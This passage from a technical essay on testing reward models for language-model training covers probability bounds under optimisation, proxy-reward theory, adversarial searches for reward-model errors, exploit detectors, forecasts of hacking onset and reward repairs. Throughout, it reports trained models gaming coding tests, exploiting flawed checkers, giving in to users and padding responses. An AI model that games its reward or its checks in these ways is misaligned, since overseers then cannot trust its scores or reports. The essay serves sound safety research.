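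On chat questions, translating the responses significantly weakened 22 of the 26 models, and replacing words with synonyms significantly weakened 20. Zang and colleagues write that 21 models failed on both requests and responses, but according to the significance markers in their results, only 15 did, and another 7 failed on responses alone. On either count, most of the models had a real flaw. Mathematics and code caused far fewer problems than chat and safety, where quality is more a matter of judgement.

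The researchers then checked whether these failures affected training. They chose five reward models that had done well in the audit and five that had done badly. With each, they trained one policy on ordinary data and another on requests and responses changed in the same ways as in the audit. GPT-5 compared the results, with instructions to ignore style. The worse a reward model had done in the audit, the more the changes harmed its policy (a rank correlation of −0.88).

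That figure is less impressive than it looks. With five good and five bad models, a correlation of about −0.76 would be typical even if the audit could only separate the two groups and couldn't rank the models within them. The training also used the same changes that the audit had tested. The experiment is therefore good evidence that sensitivity to synonyms or translation causes trouble when those variations occur in training, but it doesn't test whether the audit can predict trouble from a flaw that nobody thought to test for.

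## How far random tests can vouch for an objective under optimisation

A failed test reveals a flaw in the reward model. Passing every test also gives the developer some assurance, which simple probability can quantify. It is harder to say how much of that assurance remains once training moves the policy towards whatever outputs the reward favours.

### What a run of passed tests establishes

Suppose a tester draws outputs at random from the reference policy, the model as it stands before optimisation. A test fails if the output is bad but the reward scores it highly. If failures have probability p, the chance that N independent tests contain none is (1 − p)^N. When this chance is below 5%, the tester can rule out that value of p with 95% confidence. The largest value that the tester can't rule out satisfies

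$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If QuickCheck's default 100 tests all pass, the failure rate is below about 3%, and if 3,000 tests all pass, it is below 0.1%. This bound doesn't depend on the number of possible outputs or on how complicated the reward is, which makes it attractive for a neural network that nobody can inspect.

The 3/N bound assumes that the tester detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/N. The bound also applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. In Claessen and Hughes's unification tests, at most five of 100 passing tests were on non-trivial cases, so the failure rate on such cases could still be as high as 45%.

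### Adding an optimiser

Suppose bad outputs have a total probability of 0.0001 under the reference policy, and the reward model scores them above everything else. A tester needs about 30,000 samples from that policy for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad output.

The simplest optimiser is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. It returns a bad output if any of the n is bad, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n:

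| n | Chance of returning a bad output | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 16 | 0.2% | 1.8 |
| 256 | 2.5% | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 8.2 |

KL divergence measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become, averaged over the optimised policy's outputs. For best-of-n sampling, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n.

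Best-of-n sampling makes no output more than n times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so if N tests on that policy find no failures, the failure rate under best-of-n is below about 3n/N. Keeping it below 1% at n = 16 takes 4,800 passed tests. That is easy if a program can judge the outputs, and expensive but possible if people have to.

Reinforcement learning has no such cap. Developers usually restrain it with a penalty on KL divergence, which permits large changes to rare outputs. Moving all the probability onto the bad outputs makes each of them 10,000 times as likely, and this costs only ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. In general, an optimiser that can move K nats can concentrate entirely on outputs whose original probability was e^−K. For a 95% chance of seeing one of them beforehand, the tester needs

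$$N \approx 3e^{K}$$

The number of tests needed is about 450 for 5 nats, 66,000 for 10 nats and 1.5 billion for 20 nats. Even a tight limit on KL divergence can be misleading, because KL divergence is an average. In the example, 0.6 nats is enough to raise the share of bad outputs a thousandfold, to 10%, because the other 90% of outputs barely change and keep the average low.

### Where the calculation fails in practice

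The exponential formula describes the worst case, in which the optimiser finds the bad outputs. Best-of-n sampling finds them only if it draws them. Policy gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, learn mostly from the current policy's outputs, so an output with probability 0.0001 has little influence at first.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved a version of this for a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients. They compared training on the true reward with training on a reward that is wrong only for a set of rare outputs. After training time T, the two policies differ by at most ε (in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outputs) if the set's initial probability is no more than

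$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

Here Δ is the largest error in the reward, and B measures the size of the numerical features that describe each output. The protection is temporary because the permitted probability shrinks exponentially with training time. If B is 1, each extra unit of time divides that probability by about 22,000.

Neural networks can also reach rare outputs in small steps. If a reward model gives flattery higher scores, the policy may first learn to add one compliment, which is fairly common, and then two. It can build up to ten this way, even if a response with ten compliments had almost no chance of appearing in the tester's original sample. A low initial error rate can therefore be misleading, as it was for some of Egashira and colleagues' checkers.

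In other cases the formula greatly overestimates the number of samples needed. KL divergence adds up over a long response, so a large total can come from many small changes. Suppose a writer's choice between a formal and an informal word is initially fifty-fifty, and training raises the formal word's share to 66%. Each such choice adds about 0.05 nats, so 200 of them add 10 nats. The formula then calls for 66,000 samples, but a handful of comparisons would be enough to show that the reward is higher for formal words.

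### Unhackable rewards

Since tests can miss rare flaws, a developer might hope for a reward that is imperfect but safe to optimise to any degree. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when this is possible in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a true reward and its substitute *hackable* if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and a change in policy that increases the substitute reward cannot lower the true reward.

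The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic (1 point) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (0 points), while the owner prefers the two rooms. A reward that counts both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's only options for each room are to clean it or leave it. This reward omits the kitchen, but it never scores a plan above one that the owner prefers.

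This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. One robot might always clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. On average, the reward for attic and bedroom scores the first robot higher (1 to 0.5), whereas the owner scores the second higher (1.5 to 1). Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all policies that may act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that are close to the best under the substitute reward doesn't help. With a finite set of policies, by contrast, useful unhackable pairs always exist.

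A language model chooses its words at random, so the stricter result is the relevant one. Under that result, no realistic number of tests can establish that a reward model ranks every possible policy correctly, so passing tests is a poor way to establish complete safety. But Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict. A single misranked pair of policies makes a reward hackable, even if training would never encounter either policy or the difference between them is tiny. The definition also counts policies that the reward undervalues. As they point out, a robot is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so a dishwashing reward does no harm by failing to reward that.

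### Rewards that correlate with the true one

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a less demanding standard, requiring only that a substitute reward, or proxy, correlate positively with the true reward on the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy lowers the true reward below its level under the reference policy.

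In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true goal is to shorten everyone's journey, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, journeys get shorter as average speed rises. But when researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the entry ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp for long, so a random sample of ordinary driving would have shown little sign of this problem.

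*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a smaller example. A model can produce three outputs, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature. Suppose the qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the third output has the irrelevant feature. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.58, so the worst output gets the highest reward. The correlation between reward and quality is still 0.82, because the third output is rare.

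Optimisation with a KL penalty multiplies each output's probability by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ means a weaker penalty and harder optimisation:

| λ | Share of the worst output | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 69% | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 0.005 | 99% | 0.58 | 0.30 |

Quality rises and then falls, while the reward rises throughout. A developer who saw only the reward would have no reason to stop.

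Laidlaw and colleagues proved a limit on the damage. Let r be the correlation on the reference policy, and measure both improvements in standard deviations under that policy. Then

$$\text{true improvement} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy improvement} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The term χ² also measures how far the policy has moved. It is the squared relative change in each output's probability, averaged over the reference policy. In the example, the theorem guarantees an improvement of at least 0.37 standard deviations at λ = 0.1, and the actual improvement is 0.55. At λ = 0.01, it guarantees only that quality falls by no more than 1.8 standard deviations, and the actual fall is 1.6.

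Squaring makes χ² much more sensitive than KL divergence to rare outputs. Putting all the probability on outputs that originally had a probability of 0.0001 costs 9.2 nats of KL divergence, but raises χ² to 9,999. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend a χ² penalty, applied to the situations a policy reaches as well as to its actions. In a simulation of diabetes care, for example, giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in action, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median true reward for three of their five environments, where higher is better (the first two columns are in thousands):

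| | Traffic | Diabetes care | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | Not tested |

The penalties clearly help, but these figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which would be harder to identify without the true reward. For the chatbot, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The researchers didn't train on this model directly because they found that it could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

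Rare outputs can dominate r, which makes it harder to estimate than it looks. A tester could have people rate a few hundred outputs from the reference policy, then use the theorem to judge how much optimisation is safe, but the sample might miss the outputs that matter most. In the three-output example, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of missing the third output. The other two would give a correlation of exactly 1, and the theorem would then appear to permit unlimited optimisation. If bad outputs had a probability of 0.0001, a sample of 100 would have a 99% chance of missing them.

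### How much search a test can justify

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, applied similar mathematics to robots. Their planner considers many possible sequences of actions, scores them with a reward model learned from human comparisons, and favours the ones with high scores. If the errors in the scores have a standard deviation of σ across the candidates, the largest improvement that the planner can guarantee is

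$$\text{apparent improvement} - \sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

Suppose there are 256 candidates, their scores have a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.5. Choosing at random from the top half improves the average score by about 0.8. Here χ² is 1, so the guaranteed improvement is 0.3. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate improves the score by about 2.8, but √χ² is about 16, so the guarantee falls to −5.2. That candidate could be overrated by 8 points while the other 255 are scored almost perfectly. A tester who checked 100 candidates at random would miss it 61% of the time.

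If σ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores themselves, no amount of search can guarantee any improvement.

In simulations, harder search reduced the true return by up to 76%, while the reward models still agreed with 75% to 97% of held-out comparisons. In a drawer-opening task, the planner started from a policy that copied demonstrations and opened the drawer in all 10 of its own runs. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of video clips without knowing the true returns, and was right about 97.6% of the pairs in which they expressed a preference. With a reward model trained on these judgements, the planner opened the drawer in all 20 runs under the gentlest search and in none under harder search. The planner was capable of the task, since it outperformed the copied policy when given the true reward.

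Increasing the number of computer-generated comparisons from 500 to 2,000 made hard search safe in the drawer task, but hard search still reduced the return from 977 to 319 in the plate-sliding task.

Bakshi and Bose also estimated σ from 100 ranked pairs of candidates and limited the search accordingly. This was the safest remedy they tested, and it kept 86% to 94% of the copied policy's return on the two tasks. But the copied policy did better on both tasks without any search. The method also can't detect a bias that the reward model shares with the person who ranks the candidates.

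### Overoptimisation and repeated training

When researchers plot true quality against distance from the reference policy, the curve often rises and then falls, as in the example with three outputs. They call the fall overoptimisation. A common remedy is to collect new comparisons on the trained policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Outputs too rare to appear in the original sample may be common in the new one.

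*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of this process. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human judges, and much smaller reward models learned from its preferences on 1,000 instructions per round. The policy was a language model with 410 million parameters.

In the first round, true quality collapsed once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model still had positive scores at such distances. Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained with every method tested. Continuing from the previous round's policy was risky because a policy that had already overoptimised often failed to recover.

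By the worst-case formula, ruling out every possible flaw within 200 nats would take about 10^87 tests. A few thousand new comparisons helped a lot, so the real flaws can't all have been that hard to find. But the comparisons helped because they came from policies that had already exploited the reward, so they don't show that sampling the original model would have worked as well. The evidence is also limited because the models were small, the KL penalty was very weak, and the simulated judge lacked the inconsistencies of real people.

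### Does accuracy predict the results of training?

Developers rarely calculate any of these bounds. They usually choose a reward model by its benchmark accuracy, so it matters whether that accuracy predicts what happens when a policy trains on the reward model.

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, after reversing a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs. They then measured how much of the possible improvement each substitute delivered. The rank correlation between a substitute's accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, which they ran without a KL penalty. Substitutes with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different results.

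Testing five responses per prompt instead of two improved the predictions slightly, raising the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to as much as 0.69. This advantage largely disappeared for PPO when the researchers held the number of human comparisons constant. Drawing the test responses from the model to be optimised did not consistently help. The quality of the responses mattered more. For PPO, the most informative tests compared very good responses with middling ones, probably because the model soon moves away from producing poor ones during training. Randomly reversed labels are a fairly mild kind of error, so accuracy may be less informative about reward models with systematic biases.

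*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. In most of its categories, a reward model has to pick the one right response out of four. The researchers used 113 reward models for best-of-16 selection on seven sets of tasks, and the correlation between benchmark score and performance was 0.87. This is a strong result for a test that needs no training. It also fits the earlier calculation, since best-of-16 makes no output more than 16 times as likely and so rarely selects responses very different from the kind in a benchmark.

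The benchmark was much less informative about PPO. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models and found that low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results. But reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, provided that they suited the policy. Performance dropped sharply if the reward model came from a different model family than the policy or was trained on different kinds of prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. The researchers conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for successful training.

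A reward model can also be accurate but teach slowly. Suppose one reward model gives three responses scores of 1, 0 and −1, and another gives them 0.01, 0 and −0.01. Both rank the responses identically, but the second provides a much weaker signal. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that training is slow if the scores of the policy's likely outputs vary too little, however accurate the ranking. They then trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters using several reward models, including one that they had deliberately made perfectly accurate but with little variation. After one pass through the data, the correlations with the gain in true reward were:

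| Measured before training | Correlation with true gain |
|---|---|
| Variance of the scores | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own outputs | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' outputs | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers had designed to be accurate and slow, so they don't mean that accuracy is harmful. With longer training, the true reward under less accurate models levelled off sooner and could fall. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always best for best-of-n sampling, where only the ranking matters.

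Other studies found that accuracy doesn't reliably predict reward hacking either, a much more worrying failure than slow learning. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models with similar scores on three benchmarks. Reward rose steadily during training with both, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that higher scores on RewardBench didn't necessarily lead to better chatbots, and that vulnerability to hacking mattered more. A reward model with 7 billion parameters encouraged ever longer responses, whereas one with 72 billion kept their length much more stable.

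Some benchmarks predict the results of training with a reward model much better than others. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. The reward models' accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, compared with less than 10% for an existing multilingual benchmark.

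Shang and colleagues tried to make accuracy a better measure by giving more weight to errors that are likely to harm training. Some errors are harmless, such as giving a bad response a score that is wrong but still low. Others can help. Training can get stuck on a mediocre response that is much more common than an excellent one, and a reward that wrongly scores the mediocre response low may lead the policy to the excellent one sooner. The weighted measures usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

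### Program synthesis also optimises

Systems such as LeetProof optimise against specifications by searching for a program that a prover will accept, so a lack of optimisation doesn't explain why random tests work for specifications. A search that prefers short programs would soon find that always returning 0 satisfies the postcondition 0 ≤ y.

Unlike a reward model, though, a specification doesn't rank the outputs it accepts. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are correct, 0.01% are wrong but accepted by the specification, and the specification rejects the rest. If the search picks an accepted output at random, it will choose a wrong one about 0.1% of the time, however many candidates it tries. If it instead used a reward model that scores the wrong outputs highest, it would choose a wrong one almost every time, given enough candidates.

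The leaky tests in Zhang's comparison offered the same protection because they rewarded wrong programs no more than correct ones. This protection depends on correct outputs being common enough. If only 0.001% of outputs were correct, 91% of the accepted ones would be wrong. The same danger exists in program synthesis on hard tasks, where a trivial program that exploits a weak specification may be far easier to find and prove than the intended one.

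The 3/N bound applies to specifications too, but a specification's testers are freer to choose a useful distribution. For a 95% chance of exposing the faulty sorting specification that allowed extra elements, a tester would need roughly 28,000 random four-element lists, but only 11 lists made by inserting a number into the correct output. The tester could make those lists because the correct output was known and any other list was wrong. With a reward model, a tester can also move away from the reference policy's usual outputs, for example by using the scores to guide the search, but somebody still has to judge the outputs found.

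## Using the reward model to guide the search for its own errors

A tester can also use the reward model's scores to decide which outputs to examine. Ordinary property-based testing already has this kind of guided search. Löscher (2021), in *Module proper_target*, describes a version that replaces purely random generation with a search strategy. The user supplies a number that measures how close each input came to breaking the property.

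A presentation on PropEr (2018), a testing tool for the language Erlang, gives an example of guided search. The tester generates networks of 42 nodes and checks whether every node is fewer than 21 steps from one particular node, the sink. This property is false, but 100,000 random tests all passed, presumably because long chains are rare in random networks. A guided search, which made small changes to a network and favoured those that increased the greatest distance from the sink, found a counterexample after 1,548 tests on average. Even tests that pass can guide the search, because a network whose farthest node is 15 steps from the sink is a better starting point than one whose farthest node is 10 steps away.

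For a reward model, the score can play the same role. In the earlier example, the highest-scoring outputs were bad but had a total probability of only 0.0001, so a tester had to judge about 30,000 random outputs to be fairly sure of finding one. If the reward model scores those 30,000 outputs first, the tester needs to judge only the top one. A search that builds an output in small steps can reach outputs that no sample of this size would contain.

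### Judging what the search finds

Anyone can confirm the counterexample in the network by counting steps. With a reward model, excellent responses should also score high, so the tester needs a second source of judgement to establish that a high score is an error.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model. They trained a policy by reinforcement learning to write responses that the two models disagree about, by maximising

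$$r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y)$$

Here r₁ is the reward model under test, r₂ is the second reward model, and λ is greater than 1, so the search puts most weight on finding responses that r₂ scores very low. The search also requires r₁ to score the response above an ordinary model's average for the same prompt. Without this requirement, the search found no successful exploits in a test with simulated preferences, because a response that both reward models score low can also give a large difference.

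Four people compared ordinary responses with responses produced by attacking three leading reward models. They confirmed that the reward model had preferred the worse response in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Replacing words with synonyms exposed such errors in only 13% to 20% of cases. Training a policy on the reward model for far too long exposed them in 18% to 24%, because many of the resulting responses were still good. Each reward model had its own weakness. One gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation.

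Disagreement between reward models helps identify bad responses only in extreme cases. Its correlation with quality was −0.70 on the responses from the search, but only −0.05 on ordinary responses. The method also misses any bad response that both reward models overrate, and an AI judge can make the same mistake. For one of the reward models, Llama 3 405B confirmed only 24% of the exploits, while the human judges confirmed 83%.

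### Steering a response towards the wrong score

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, start from responses that are probably good or probably bad, and then look for ones that the reward model scores wrongly. To find a good response with a score that is too low, their method, REFORM, works as follows:

1. Train a policy on human preferences, so that it tends to write good responses.
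2. At each point in a response, take the policy's five most probable next tokens.
3. Have the reward model score the response so far with each of these tokens added. Favour tokens that lower the score, but also give weight to the policy's own probabilities, which keeps the text readable.
4. Count the finished response as a failure if it scores below the response that people rejected for that prompt.

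To find a bad response that the reward model scores too highly, the tester trains the policy on reversed preferences, then generates a response by favouring tokens that raise the score, and compares it with the response that people preferred. Choosing tokens this way requires scoring unfinished responses, which is an approximation because the reward model was trained on complete ones.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested Mistral 7B reward models on two sets of comparisons about helpfulness and harm. The sets had about 42,500 and 75,000 training pairs, and the tests used 512 examples from each. They used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check whether the steered responses were still as harmful or harmless as intended. In one clear failure, on a prompt about how to attack a financial institution, the reward model gave −1.2 to a refusal with erratic capital letters and 2.1 to a rejected response that described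 methods of attack.

Another example is less convincing. Asked what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank, the steered policy refused in garbled English and scored −3.6, while a suggestion to use dirt or cat litter scored 0.7. The refusal is harmless, but its low score isn't obviously a mistake. The evaluators rated only harmfulness, so their ratings don't show whether people would prefer the refusal.

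REFORM was much better than random changes at finding good responses with low scores. It had no clear advantage at finding bad responses with high scores, which random changes also found. REFORM also missed some failures. It found more of them when it considered ten or more tokens at each step, but this made the text less readable.

This complicates the case against random testing, because reward hacking depends mainly on bad responses with high scores. But the tests were only loosely random, since Pathmanathan and Huang asked a language model, once per example, to make a random change to the response. Such changes stay close to existing bad responses. Bukharin and colleagues' results suggest that small changes find some high-scoring bad responses, but that a policy trained to look for them finds many more.

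### Training a detector alongside the search

A guided search produces examples of exploits, which a developer can use to train a detector. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a search policy and a detector together in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. The policy, called the Hacker, learns to write responses that a frozen reward model scores highly. A second network, the Auditor, estimates the probability that a response is good and not an exploit. The Hacker's reward falls when this probability is low, which pushes it towards exploits that the Auditor doesn't yet detect, and the Auditor then trains on those exploits.

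The Auditor takes as input the reward model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes just before the final score. Two responses with the same score can have very different activations. The Auditor's examples of genuine responses are those that people preferred. Its examples of exploits, which nobody has to label by hand, are Hacker responses that outscore the preferred response but whose activations differ from the rejected response's in an unusual direction.

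When a new policy later trains on the reward model, the Auditor's estimate A reduces the reward r for suspicious responses:

$$r_{\text{adjusted}} = r \times A^{\gamma}$$

The researchers reported an average A of 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, a response with an A of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with an A of 0.21 keeps 4%.

They tried this on three known problems: giving in to users who dispute a correct answer, writing needlessly long responses, and gaming the tests in coding tasks. For comparison, they also used the Hacker's responses to retrain the reward model, without an Auditor. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

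| Measure | Before training | Ordinary training | Retrained reward model | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to the user | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Response length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Games the coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Solves the coding task | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The Auditor did best on every measure except helpfulness, where it nearly matched ordinary training. Two other language models gave similar results.

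An Auditor is less certain to recognise an unfamiliar exploit. In each test, it had to rank a genuine response above an exploit. Auditors trained on either giving in to users or response length, then tested on the other, ranked the pair correctly about 75% to 77% of the time. When either the training or the test involved coding, the figure was only 55% to 62%, and guessing would give 50%. Hacking behaviour carried over to new problems more easily than detection did. A Hacker trained only to game coding tests gave in to users 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%.

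The method also relies on the preferred responses being good. Beigi and colleagues checked theirs against separate measures of each problem. If a developer had no such measure and people had preferred flattery, the genuine examples would include flattering responses, and the Auditor would learn to approve them.

### How common are the failures?

A guided search deliberately picks unusual outputs, so its results don't bound the reference policy's failure rate the way a run of passed random tests does. If the search finds ten exploits, the policy might produce such outputs once in a hundred attempts or once in a billion.

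Importance sampling can in principle recover the natural exploit rate. The tester makes the model start with a chosen piece of reasoning, measures how often it goes on to exploit the task, and multiplies that frequency by the probability that the model would have started that way on its own. Suppose that in one of every million attempts, a model would begin by planning to copy the expected output. If the tester supplies this beginning every time and 20% of the completions are exploits, attempts that begin this way contribute 0.2 exploits per million to the natural rate.

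EleutherAI tried this on GPT-OSS 20B at several points while the model was learning to exploit flawed checkers in coding problems. To get natural-sounding beginnings, the researchers trained a copy of the model on exploitative solutions without reasoning, then had the copy write its own reasoning for new solutions. At the first checkpoint, importance sampling gave an estimated exploit rate of 3 in a billion, but the measured rate was about 3 in 10,000, roughly 100,000 times higher. At a later checkpoint, the estimate was 1.4, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

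Many early exploits looked accidental. At one early checkpoint, the reasoning for 35 of 56 exploits contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". The estimates were low partly because the beginnings the tester chose were mostly about exploiting the checker on purpose, so they missed the most common route to an exploit.

The trend in the estimates was more useful. Over just the first three checkpoints, it perfectly separated six cases where an exploit later became common from ten where it didn't. But this was an easy test, since eight of the ten came from models that had never trained on exploits. All the models also learned from worked examples rather than through reinforcement learning. Because the method needs checkpoints from the training run, it can warn of an exploit early in training but can't predict one before training starts.

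### Forecasting when hacking begins

Even a perfect estimate of the starting policy's exploit rate may not predict what happens in training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small language models on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. In one version, the model could write its own test function and earn full reward by passing it. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts were hacks.

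A policy that hacked more often before training sometimes reached this point later than one that hacked less. With the same starting policy, the onset also depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem. Hacking started earlier with more attempts, probably because the model had more chances to discover a rare exploit. It also tended to start earlier when the easy problems came first. Deng and colleagues suggest that when the hard problems are all at the end, correct solutions are too rare to compete with the exploits.

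For each problem, the SimHack simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack, and anything else, rather than modelling the network's weights. It samples attempts, then adjusts these probabilities as training would. The adjustments also affect other problems, because a model rewarded for hacking one task may become more likely to hack the next. The simulator estimates the size of these effects from a few real training runs.

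Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict the onset for a model with 4 billion, under eight training recipes it hadn't seen. The typical error was 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Five real runs of each recipe predicted five further runs less accurately, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. The simulator can predict better than real runs because onset varies a lot between runs of the same recipe, and simulating each recipe 100 times takes little compute.

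The researchers also designed several problem orders and used SimHack to choose four of them. In real training with these orders, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and the model solved slightly more problems legitimately before it began hacking.

These are strong results for a forecast made before the target run. However, SimHack needs earlier runs in the same environment and a detector for the hack, so it can't predict an exploit that nobody has seen. Delaying the hack's onset also leaves the loophole in place. For a new reward model with unknown flaws, a developer would have to find the exploits first, perhaps through guided search, and then do small training runs to learn how they spread.

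### Repairing the reward

When a search finds a bad response with a high score, a developer can add it to the reward model's training data as the worse response in a pair. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs and retrained their reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the same attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking began. The repair barely changed the model's score on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, which rose from 83.3% to 84.0%.

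More pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the exploits were too similar. The full process took three times as much computation as ordinary training, since each search took as much as training a policy.

To repair reward models, Pathmanathan and Huang retrained them from scratch on both the old and new data. This made the models less sensitive on average to padding, misspellings and other changes, but accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell slightly, from 68.8% to 67.0% on the larger dataset. When they instead fine-tuned the existing reward model on the failures alone, its accuracy dropped to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

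*RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for general patterns behind the errors. From 50 pairs of responses, it identified six suspicious preferences in a reward model, including preferences for redundant detail and prestigious-sounding language. Training on examples that target these preferences improved three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general accuracy.

Developers can repair handwritten rewards in a similar way. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the original reward and learn a correction to add to it. They train a policy on the current reward, ask how its trajectories compare with those of a reference policy, and update the correction. The update is designed to leave the rewards for both trajectories unchanged if the original reward ranks them correctly. Otherwise, it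 is designed to favour lowering the reward for the worse trajectory over raising it for the better one.

One test of the method is a simple game in which an agent should water tomatoes. A sprinkler square makes every tomato look watered, so the original reward encourages the agent to go there and ignore the plants. Lowering the reward for that square fixes the problem without relearning the rest of the task. In this game and in simulations of traffic, diabetes care and a pandemic, the method did at least as well as the alternatives, usually with fewer comparisons. The comparisons were generated from the known true reward, and real people's would be less consistent.

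Each round of this kind of repair has to train a policy to expose the next flaw, so it isn't a test that can be run before training. The repair also may not last. In the diabetes simulation, results eventually got worse when training on the repaired reward ran longer than it had during the repair process.

### When a repair moves the flaw

A repaired reward may also have a different flaw. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on a leading reward model's score minus a penalty for long responses. The average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. One likely reason is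 that a model can shorten its responses by leaving out expressions of doubt.

This repair would have passed a test that measured only length. The researchers found a similar problem in a published method for removing length bias. Across all responses in one benchmark, the method reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Yet among responses to the *same* prompt, four leading reward models now tended to score shorter ones higher, and in three of these models this bias was stronger than the original.

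Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a real repair from one that moves the flaw or does more harm than good. This holds even if the tester knows the true reward of every test response. Their proof keeps the test responses the same and changes the reference policy. Training then moves towards different outputs, so the same repair may help one policy and harm another.

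This is a serious objection to relying on benchmarks, because their responses usually come from other models. It is a weaker objection to tests on the reference policy's own outputs, though a sample of those can still miss the rare outputs that training will favour.

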